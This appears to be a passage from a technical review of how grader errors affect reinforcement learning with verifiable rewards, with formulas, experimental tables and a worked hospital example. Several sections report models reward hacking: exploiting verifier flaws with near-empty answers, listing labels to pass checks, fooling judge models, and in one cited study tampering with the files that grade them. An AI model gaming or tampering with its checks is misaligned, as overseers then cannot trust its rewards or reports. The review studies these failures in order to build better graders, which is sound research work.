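This number is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the grader accepts four of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1 and each rejected answer has −1. If it accepts only one, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38 each. A lone accepted answer therefore has an unusually strong effect on training, and on a hard problem it may well be a false positive. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

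Training can amplify grader errors that have little effect on a benchmark score. Suppose a grader accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1 in 200 of a model's answers contain it. On a benchmark, the phrase can raise the score by at most half a percentage point. But if each training step grades 256 answers, about one per step will contain the phrase. Even if the model has no information about the flaw, the phrase becomes slightly more common each time it earns a reward that other wrong answers don't, so later steps reward it more often.

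*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that you can't tell from a log of the training run how many of the accepted answers are correct. Correctness affects training only through the reward, so the log would look the same whether every accepted answer was correct or half of them were wrong. Finding out requires other information, such as an expert's check of some of the accepted answers.

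They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. When the team checked a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the test answers were correct. The team had taught the model the shortcut beforehand, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a shortcut but not how a model discovers one.

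### Random errors

Random errors are the easiest to analyse. Suppose a grader's false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and false-negative rate $\rho^-$ are the same whatever an answer says. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one $1-\rho^-$. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If a share $\pi$ of the answers are correct, the average reward is $\rho^+ + J\pi$. Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives

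$$\text{correct: } J(1-\pi), \qquad \text{wrong: } -J\pi.$$

With a perfect grader these would be $1-\pi$ and $-\pi$, so random errors multiply both by $J$. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too.)

The comparison of a rule checker and a model verifier that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), who used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their error rates give

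$$J_{\text{rule}} = 1 - 0 - 0.104 = 0.896, \qquad J_{\text{model}} = 1 - 0.336 - 0.162 = 0.502.$$

By this measure, the rule checker's training signal is almost 1.8 times as strong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ implies for a whole training run. If $b$ is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their simplest model

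$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as $J$ is positive, then, the grader's errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when $J$ is 0.5, but this is only a rough guide because $\sigma$ also depends on the errors. By their formulas, random false negatives slow the end of training much more, with the remaining share of wrong answers shrinking in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$.

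Experiments support the general picture. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, which Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so $J$ was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although $J$ was higher, at 0.4.

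Two graders with the same $J$ can also have different effects. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, a model trained against a grader with $J = 0.3$ scored 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With an error-free grader, it scored 20.8.

One result appears to contradict the theory. A grader that assigns rewards at random has a $J$ of zero, so a model should learn nothing from it. But *Spurious Rewards* (2026) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still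 disagree about the cause, which matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real graders fail on particular kinds of answer, and a model can learn to write more answers of that kind, or fewer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which code can always determine the right answer. They added errors to the grader on purpose, trained two models for 500 steps with each version, and then measured the models' true accuracy on new sums:

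| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
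| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. More training might have closed the gap, but developers usually have a fixed budget. Egashira and colleagues are therefore a little too optimistic when they conclude that random errors only delay learning.

Rejecting the LaTeX format did almost no harm, because the models stopped using it. Accepting near misses was much worse, because within about 50 steps the models learned to get close enough that the grader accepted nearly all their wrong answers. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the advantages disappeared and accuracy stopped improving well below the normal level.

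The grader applied the same rule to both words, but they had very different effects. With the polite word, accuracy levelled off but didn't collapse, because a model can add a polite opening to a correct calculation. To use the programming language's name, the models wrote something that looked like code and made up its output instead of doing the sum, so the reward for the word also reinforced this habit.

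To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they first measured how often it appeared in the untrained model's answers and whether those answers were better or worse than average. Common phrases associated with worse answers led to collapse. Phrases associated with better answers led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first. Rare phrases associated with worse answers did little harm because they disappeared before the model could learn to rely on them. Two phrases were associated with slightly worse answers to almost the same degree, but OLMo's accuracy after training was 2% with the phrase that initially appeared in 12.8% of answers and 89% with the one that initially appeared in 5.9%.

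$J$ can't predict these results. The grader that rewarded the programming language's name accepted every correct answer, so $\rho^-$ was zero and $J = 1-\rho^+$ could never be negative. Both models still ended up far less accurate than they started, although the worst outcome under the theory was no learning. The theory can also underestimate learning. Another grader rejected any answer that language-detection software classified as English, so $J$ was close to zero at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved.

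A lower error rate does not guarantee a better result either. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained against it ended up less accurate. This is probably because the one-sided error pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

An experiment with a model that could already get close to the right answers is more worrying for mathematics checkers. Rewarding near misses made the model's accuracy collapse at every tolerance tested except 0.0001, where accuracy stayed flat throughout training. The SymPy cascade that Xin audited uses the same relative tolerance.

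### Rule checkers and learned verifiers in mathematics

Huang and colleagues trained models against graders that people use, whereas Egashira and colleagues used artificial errors. Huang and colleagues first tested the graders on a fixed set of answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, collected 8,000 answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human labels (kappa of 0.93).

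The simplest of the three rule checkers tested, which mainly compares strings, had the 86% average recall mentioned earlier. The other two averaged 92% and 93%. Recall ranged from 78% to 88% on the hardest of the four sets, and from 35% to 58% on a separate set of science questions.

Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are hard for rules to match. As a model improves, a rule checker may therefore fail to reward a larger share of its correct answers.

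Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from the rules alone, and from hybrid graders that asked a small model to review any answer the rules had rejected. The table gives the best result from each run, averaged over six benchmarks for the mathematics sets and from one benchmark for science:

| Grader during training | Mathematics, first set | Mathematics, harder set | Science |
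|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then an untrained 1.5B verifier | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then another team's trained 1.5B verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned 1.5B verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The untrained verifier raised the score by 2.3 points and made training take about a quarter longer. The gain persisted as training went on, so training longer with the rules alone wouldn't have made up for it.

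Huang and colleagues made their own verifier by fine-tuning the untrained one on about 20,000 examples of good verdicts. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised recall from 49% to 62% and precision from 68% to 73%. Training against this more accurate verifier still produced worse models. After about 450 steps on the first mathematics set, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades for the same model did not. The model had started to submit near-empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted, and its accuracy later collapsed. On science questions, even the best version of the model was slightly worse than before training.

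The untrained verifier could also be fooled. Huang and colleagues gave it various kinds of worthless answers, and for most kinds it accepted between 5% and 26% of the answers. The model in training never exploited this, perhaps because it was too weak to find the right kind of answer. A training run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a stronger model won't fool the verifier.

A discriminative verifier did much better, accepting at most about 1% of the main kinds of worthless answer. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's grades, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME was still rising at the end. They suggest that the text of an answer can steer a generative verifier's reasoning, while a discriminative verifier writes out no reasoning.

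That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. The discriminative verifier has twice as many parameters as the one that failed and was trained on different data. The other team's verifier also writes out its reasoning, but models trained with it did well in all three settings. The process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues trained against return only scores, but flaws in those models still drove rewards up while accuracy stayed near zero.

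### Deterministic checks

Models can reward hack symbolic checks, even though persuasive wording has no effect on a parser or a test suite. A deterministic check rewards the same wrong output every time, which can make a false positive easier to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues changed their grader so that the programming language's name earned a reward only half the time, the models no longer exploited it and learned almost normally.

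Gupta and Joshi describe a case from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Code checks whether the model's answer assigns the right label to each example. Suppose the examples are six patients, and the rule is that patients over 65 get a reduced dose. A model could state the rule, or it could write "Patients 2, 3 and 6 get a reduced dose." Both answers pass because they label all six patients correctly, but the list doesn't show whether a seventh patient should get a reduced dose.

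Models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) learned to list labels instead of finding the rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In one training run, the check's reward and the true quality of the answers began to diverge at about step 250. The check's code had no bug, but the designers wanted to know whether the model had found the rule, and the code tested only a proxy for that, whether the labels were right.

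The fix was another symbolic check. If code renames and reorders the patients, a real rule still gives the right labels, but a list of names doesn't. When a check like this was the reward, the gap between reward and quality stayed close to zero. So a symbolic check can be a sound reward once someone has noticed what it leaves out.

A model can also attack the check itself if it can edit the files that grade it. According to Gupta and Joshi, *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained models with this access on programming problems. The models' first attempts to tamper with the grading failed, so they went back to solving problems for a while. Later attempts succeeded, most readily where honest solutions rarely earned a reward. One model ended up tampering in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Blocking access to the grading files would have prevented this, but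 better tests wouldn't have.

Not every false positive causes this kind of damage. Zhang ran the most careful study of ordinary weak test suites, using 250 MBPP exercises. One group of models earned rewards for passing the few original tests, and the other for passing the far larger set of extra tests. Everything else was the same, and the comparison was repeated with five random seeds.

The weak tests exaggerated the models' progress without measurably reducing their ability. With the weak tests, the models earned 8.37 points more reward, but they scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 exercises they hadn't trained on, graded with the extra tests. Zhang had decided in advance to count a difference below 1.5 points as harmless, and the upper bound was 0.75 points.

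The share of rewards that went to false positives didn't grow during training. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and on the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. The weak tests therefore seem to have let existing kinds of mistakes through without teaching the models a way to exploit them. In a follow-up with two other small models, the share hadn't grown after 800 steps, although the evidence for one of them was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

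Helff and colleagues' models could use the same shortcut on every task. But a program that fails on an empty list passes only the exercises whose tests omit that case, so a model that learns this mistake gains almost nothing on other exercises. This probably explains most of the difference between the two results, and it fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

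Zhang's result may not extend to larger models, because it comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that wrote short functions. A stronger model working on real software has more ways to pass a test without solving the problem. Rajan found that a newer attacker did this on far more of SWE-bench Verified's tests than an older one.

Zhang also found that a small check before training can show where a test suite will reward wrong code. The check sampled 16 solutions to each exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In exercises where it found such solutions, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% in the other exercises. Eighteen exercises produced about half of all the false positives, so repairing their test suites would have removed much of the problem.

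### Training on rubrics

A rubric-based reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric itself is flawed. Suppose the hospital's rubric gives credit for considering the patient's kidney function. If the judge gives credit to an answer that never mentions the kidneys, the judge has made an error. But if an answer mentions failing kidneys and then recommends the full dose, a judge that gives credit may be applying the criterion exactly as written. In that case the rubric is at fault, and a more accurate judge would give the same reward.

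Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence of both problems, as Gupta and Joshi report. They compared a weak judge's verdicts with those of a panel of frontier models:

| Subject | Unmet criteria that the weak judge credited | Met criteria that it didn't credit | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.829 |
| Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.758 |

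Much of the model's apparent improvement late in training came from the medical judge's errors. Among the criteria for which the model newly gained credit, the share it hadn't really met grew from 39% to 65% during training. This happened even though the judge should be a good source of rewards as measured by its $J$, which is not much lower than the 0.896 of the rule checker for mathematics.

The trend did not appear with a stronger judge, so a better judge seems to fix the first problem. The second problem remained even with the stronger judge, since other judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to meet more of the rubric's criteria, but those criteria left out much of what made an answer good.

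The harm a faulty rubric does also depends on the kind of fault. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2026) deliberately damaged rubrics before training. When the rubrics rewarded the opposite of what they should, the trained model's score fell from 23.4 to 2.9. Leaving out some criteria did much less harm. This resembles the difference between a negative $J$ and a small positive one, although here the fault is in the criteria rather than the verdicts.

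Models don't exploit every flaw in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave judges eight artificial biases. Models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. A short trial run could therefore miss a flaw that a model would exploit in a longer run.

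It is also hard to measure whether rubric training has worked, because the final evaluation usually relies on a model too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models learned to exploit every judge that gave verdicts without reasoning first, whatever its size. Models trained against judges that did reason learned to write answers that also fooled a separate, stronger judge, and one had a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. Mahmoud and colleagues' 78.4% also comes from model judges, so people would have to compare the answers to find out how much worse the trained model had become.

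## How can the two be combined on one output?

Rule checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while a model in training can learn to produce wrong answers that a learned verifier accepts. Developers therefore often use both on the same output. They can divide the requirements between code and the verifier, have the verifier review only what the code rejects, let the verifier adjust a score within limits that the code sets, or cap the score of any output that does something forbidden.

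### Dividing the requirements

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained models on instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. For constraints on length, format and keywords, a language model wrote short Python checks in advance, and the team found almost no errors when they read the code. During training, the reasoning model QwQ-32B read each response once and judged whether it met all the remaining constraints, such as those on style and content. The Python checks and QwQ-32B each give a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is the average of the two, so a response that passes every Python check but has the wrong tone gets 0.5.

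Before training, the team tested the grader on pairs of responses, where it had to pick the one that followed the instruction better:

| Grader | Worse response breaks only length, format or keyword rules | Worse response breaks only other constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Model only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

(Guessing would be right half the time, so these figures probably count ties as failures.)

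Training with both code checks and a model judge raised an early version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval. With the model judging every constraint, it reached 81.7%, so the code added less than one would expect from the test on pairs. With code alone, it reached only 74.7%, although IFEval consists entirely of rules that code can check. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because code could not check about 78% of the constraints in their training data, so the code-only reward did not cover them.

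Su and colleagues have a language model decide which constraints to check with code. Given the instruction "If you recommend a reduced dose, explain why in under 50 words", the model first translates it into a formula, roughly "not reduced, or (explains why and under 50 words)". It then labels each constraint as logical or semantic, and writes a Python check for each logical constraint and a grading prompt for each semantic one. The solver Z3 combines the verdicts according to the formula.

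They tested this on 820 outputs, of which 429 broke their instructions. The last column gives $J$, which is 1 minus the two error rates:

| Grader (all using GPT-4.1) | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 347 (80.9%) | 2 (0.5%) | 0.19 |
| Formula, with a model checking every constraint | 81 (18.9%) | 49 (12.5%) | 0.69 |
| Formula, with code and a model | 23 (5.4%) | 18 (4.6%) | 0.90 |

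In all 23 remaining false positives, GPT-4.1 had altered the output while copying it into the Python check, and the altered version met the constraint. Having the code read the original text would prevent this. Of the 18 false negatives, 12 came from the model misjudging a semantic constraint.

The method depends on the model sorting the constraints correctly. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, mislabelled at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 cases. For example, to test whether a text was about education, it wrote code that looked for the word "education". With this model, the system rejected about three-quarters of the good outputs. Newer models probably sort constraints better, but deciding whether code can check a requirement still depends on understanding the requirement.

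### Reviewing the rule's rejections

Code and a model can also grade the same requirement. In a cascade, the code runs first, and the model grades only the answers that the code has rejected. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a cascade for mathematics. If a rule checker can't match an answer to the reference, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reads the problem, the reference and the answer, and outputs "True" or "False".

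They also ran the audit of rejected answers that Gupta and Joshi cite. Rejecting correct answers wastes training problems, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt at a problem gets the same reward. At one point early in training, the rule checker marked all eight of a model's attempts wrong on 50% of the problems, but all eight were actually wrong on about 35%.

Adding the small model to the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 58.6% to 68.7% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for rules to match. On three ordinary benchmarks, the changes ranged from −1.2 to +1.0 points. The true gain on those benchmarks may be larger, because only the rule checker graded them. However, Xu and colleagues trained on problems where the rule checker was known to make mistakes, which favours the cascade. Huang and colleagues' similar grader produced an average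 gain of 2.3 points.

The model can account for most of the answers a cascade accepts. In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a cascade to grade 6,720 answers to physics olympiad questions. The rules accepted 739, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted 1,753 of the other 5,981, so the model was responsible for 70% of the acceptances. Chen and colleagues treat the cascade's verdicts as correct, so their figures don't show how many of the 1,753 answers were actually correct. When they use the grader as a training reward, they leave the model out to avoid reward hacking, but the reward may then miss most of the correct answers.

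A cascade can also send the model answers that code could grade alone. *SearchArt* (2026), which describes the training of search agents, uses a rule that either accepts an answer or returns "inconclusive", and a model scores the inconclusive answers from 0 to 1. This suits a person's name, which can have several spellings. But if the reference is a count of 10,000 and the answer is 10,001, code could reject the answer, and the model would have no chance to accept it by mistake.

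### Scoring within limits set by the rule

Tao and colleagues keep the rule's verdict and use a model to rank the answers that share it. Their method, HERO, uses a reward model, which is a learned verifier that returns a score $s$ with no fixed range. For each problem, HERO separates the answers that the rule accepted from those it rejected. It then rescales the scores within each set:

$$\text{reward} = c + 0.05\left(2\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} - 1\right),$$

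where $c$ is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the set. (For harder training problems, they use 0.1 instead of 0.05.)

Suppose the rule rejects three answers with reward-model scores of 2, 5 and 8 and accepts two with scores of 1 and 6. The rejected answers get rewards of −0.05, 0 and 0.05, and the accepted ones get 0.95 and 1.05. The answer with the highest reward-model score was rejected, so it still gets a much lower reward than either accepted answer.

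Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 problems whose answers a rule can check easily. These are its average scores on four benchmarks that rules can grade and two that GPT-4o graded:

| Reward | Rule-graded benchmarks | GPT-4o-graded benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Rule only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Adding the two signals did not work. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two benchmarks that GPT-4o graded, three weighted sums of the rule's verdict and the reward model's score gave results between 60.2 and 61.4, compared with 61.0 for the rule alone and 73.2 for HERO. Without the rule, training on hard-to-check problems raised the average reward from below 5 to above 40, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to almost zero.

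HERO's limits constrain the reward model less when the rule rejects every answer to a problem. If the three rejected answers above were the whole group, GRPO would divide their rewards by the standard deviation, 0.041, giving advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. These are as large as the advantages in an ordinary group, so the reward model alone would determine what the model learns from that problem. This may be why HERO's lead over the rule on the GPT-4o-graded benchmarks fell from 9.2 points to 2.3 when it was trained on problems that the rule often graded wrongly.

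### Capping the score

A weighted sum can give a dangerous answer partial credit, as it did for the advice to give all 780 units of bicarbonate. One remedy is to cap the total. In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated about 65,000 simulated office tasks for training agents, each with code that checks files and a model that judges content. The grader adds up weighted scores from both, but if the agent has crossed a "red line", the total can't exceed a set maximum. With a cap of 0.2, for instance, an answer that scores 0.9 but recommends a drug the patient is allergic to would get 0.2.

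For reinforcement learning, they instead combine the two scores with a weighted geometric mean. If the code's score is $a$, the model's score is $b$ and the weights are equal, the reward is $\sqrt{ab}$. When the files are perfect but the content is poor, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the reward is 0.5, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.625. If either score is zero, the reward is zero.

Models trained on these tasks improved by 4.1 to 8.7 points on average across six benchmarks. That gain came from the whole training programme, and Zou and colleagues neither give the value of the cap nor test its effect separately. A cap also makes some mistakes more serious, because a check that wrongly reports a forbidden action now limits the score of a good output.

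### When a second grader helps

Adding a second grader can give worse results than using the first one alone. The first two rows of the table below show the error rates of the rule checker and the model that Cai, Wang and colleagues compared on MATH-500. This example assumes that the two graders' errors are independent.

If the combined grader accepts an answer whenever either one does, as a cascade does, it rejects a correct answer only when both reject it. It also accepts every wrong answer that the model accepts:

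$$\rho^- = 0.104 \times 0.162 = 0.017, \qquad \rho^+ = 0.336, \qquad J = 0.647.$$

If it accepts an answer only when both do, no wrong answer passes, but a correct one has to survive both graders:

$$\rho^- = 1 - 0.896 \times 0.838 = 0.249, \qquad \rho^+ = 0, \qquad J = 0.751.$$

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
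| Model alone | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 |
| Accept if either accepts | 33.6% | 1.7% | 0.647 |
| Accept only if both accept | 0% | 24.9% | 0.751 |
| Accept if either accepts, with a model that accepts 2% of wrong answers | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.963 |

Both combinations are worse than the rule alone with the original model, but the cascade is better than the rule alone with a model that accepts only 2% of wrong answers. The model accepts 83.8% of the correct answers that the rule rejects, or 8.7% of all correct answers, so the cascade raises $J$ only if the model accepts fewer than 8.7% of wrong answers.

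Adding a learned verifier can help much more when the rule checker is poor. On hard-to-match answers, one rule checker that Tao and colleagues tested rejected 61.4% of correct answers and accepted 1.6% of wrong ones ($J = 0.37$). A small trained verifier rejected 50.5% and accepted 6.3% ($J = 0.43$). If their errors were independent, a cascade of the two would have a $J$ of 0.61. This fits the *TinyV* results, where the large gain was on problems whose answers are hard to match with rules.

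A stronger model's false-positive rate may fall below the break-even point even when the rule is good. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 agreed with the correct labels on 94% of 168 answers, but that figure doesn't show how many of the ten errors were false positives. If half the answers were wrong and all ten errors were false positives, the false-positive rate would be 12%, which is too high for the MATH-500 example.

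The assumption of independence often fails, because an answer in an unusual form can cause errors in both a parser and a model. The six general models that Huang and colleagues tested accepted only 49% to 59% of the correct answers that a rule checker had rejected. If the model in the last row of the table accepted half of the correct answers that the rule rejected, $J$ would be 0.93, but if it accepted none, $J$ would be 0.88, slightly lower than for the rule alone. Both graders will also be wrong when the reference answer is wrong, and Xu and colleagues found three such references through their labelling models.

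For the weaker model, the conclusion holds even if the two graders' errors aren't independent. However much the errors overlap, $J$ can't exceed 0.664 if acceptance by either grader is enough, or 0.838 if both must accept.

These figures also come from a fixed set of answers. A model in training may learn to produce answers that the second grader wrongly accepts, and the 2% figure would then no longer hold.

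### Assigning the hospital's requirements

The hospital can use code for three of its seven requirements, a combination for three, and people for the last:

| Requirement | Grader | Reason | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fits the schema | Code | A parser can decide it completely | Rejects harmless slips, such as "930 mg" in a number field |
| 2. Names a listed drug | Code | The hospital already has the list | Rejects brand names missing from the list |
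| 3. Dose equals weight times rate | Code | It is arithmetic, and code can also look up the weight and rate | Rejects sensible rounding, or accepts a wrong weight if nobody adds the lookup |
| 4. Cites a document for every factual sentence | Both | Code finds entries without a source, and a model looks for factual claims in other fields | Misses a claim in the recommendation |
| 5. Cited passages support the sentences | Both | Code compares test values and dates, and a model reads everything else | Accepts a passage that supports only part of a sentence |
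| 6. Recommendation follows from the findings | Both, with a doctor for unusual cases | Code applies the decision table, and a model judges the written reasoning | Code rejects justified exceptions, and the model accepts plausible but invalid reasoning |
| 7. Clear to its reader | People | Readers can disagree without either being wrong | Opinions vary, and people can read only a sample |

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a similar division for reports on damaged medical devices. Code compares dates, identifiers and numbers with the source. It accepts "03.11.2024" for "2024-11-03" but flags an identifier that doesn't match. For free text, the system measures how close each statement is in meaning to the source and refers doubtful cases to the user. The system caught over 83% of invented structured details and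 72% of invented statements.

For requirement 5, the hospital should use a model that reads the sentence and the passage together instead of a similarity score. "Kidney function is normal" and "Kidney function is not normal" may well get a high similarity score because they share a subject and almost all their words.

The first six requirements are all mandatory, so the hospital should release an answer only if it passes all six. In the MATH-500 example, requiring both graders to accept gained nothing because the rule already caught every wrong answer. Here, adding a model could help because it might notice an allergy that a nurse recorded in a free-text note, which the decision table for requirement 6 will miss.

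The hospital also shouldn't choose its graders by $J$, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A wrong dose that reaches a patient is far worse than a good answer that waits for a doctor's approval. Strict grading does create extra work for doctors, though. If the model's checks for requirements 4, 5 and 6 each wrongly reject 5% of good answers, and their errors are independent, doctors will have to review $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%, of the good answers unnecessarily.

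### Cost, repeatability and what to report

Running a model usually takes far more compute than running code. In Peng and colleagues' training, QwQ-32B needed eight GPUs and about three minutes to grade a batch of 512 responses, or roughly 80% of the time for each training step. A smaller verifier trained to imitate it took two minutes on one GPU, but the model trained with that verifier scored 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 84.5% for the one trained with QwQ-32B. Xu and colleagues' cascade added only 6% overhead to training, because its small model reviews only rejected answers and writes out no reasoning. They tried a version that reasoned first and found it too slow.

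Some mathematical expressions can make SymPy run almost indefinitely, so Chen and colleagues run each check in a separate process with a strict time limit. Time limits can make symbolic checks less repeatable, since a slow comparison might finish on one computer but time out on a busier one. A model's verdict can also vary between runs, and its provider may replace the model, so Chen and colleagues name the dated version of their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731.

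The log of a combined grader should record which part made each decision, because an auditor can read and rerun a rule but can't fully trust a model's explanation. Su and colleagues' system, for example, reports the constraint that failed and the code or model reasoning behind that verdict.

Anyone who publishes a score should therefore give the version and configuration of every part of the grader, including prompts, tolerances and time limits. Xin's audit showed that a library's name isn't enough. Readers also need the coverage, the number of verdicts each part decided, and both error rates.

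Developers should measure those error rates on outputs from the model they are grading. Suppose a grader accepts 600 of a model's 1,000 answers and rejects 400, and experts label 200 answers from each group. They find that 4 of the accepted answers are wrong and 20 of the rejected ones are correct. Scaling up gives about 12 wrong answers among the 600 and 40 correct ones among the 400. There are then 628 correct answers and 372 wrong ones in total, so

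$$\rho^+ = \frac{12}{372} \approx 3.2\%, \qquad \rho^- = \frac{40}{628} \approx 6.4\%.$$

Checking only the accepted answers would give the precision, 98%, but neither error rate. If the grader supplies a training reward, the experts should label new samples throughout training, because the model's answers will change.
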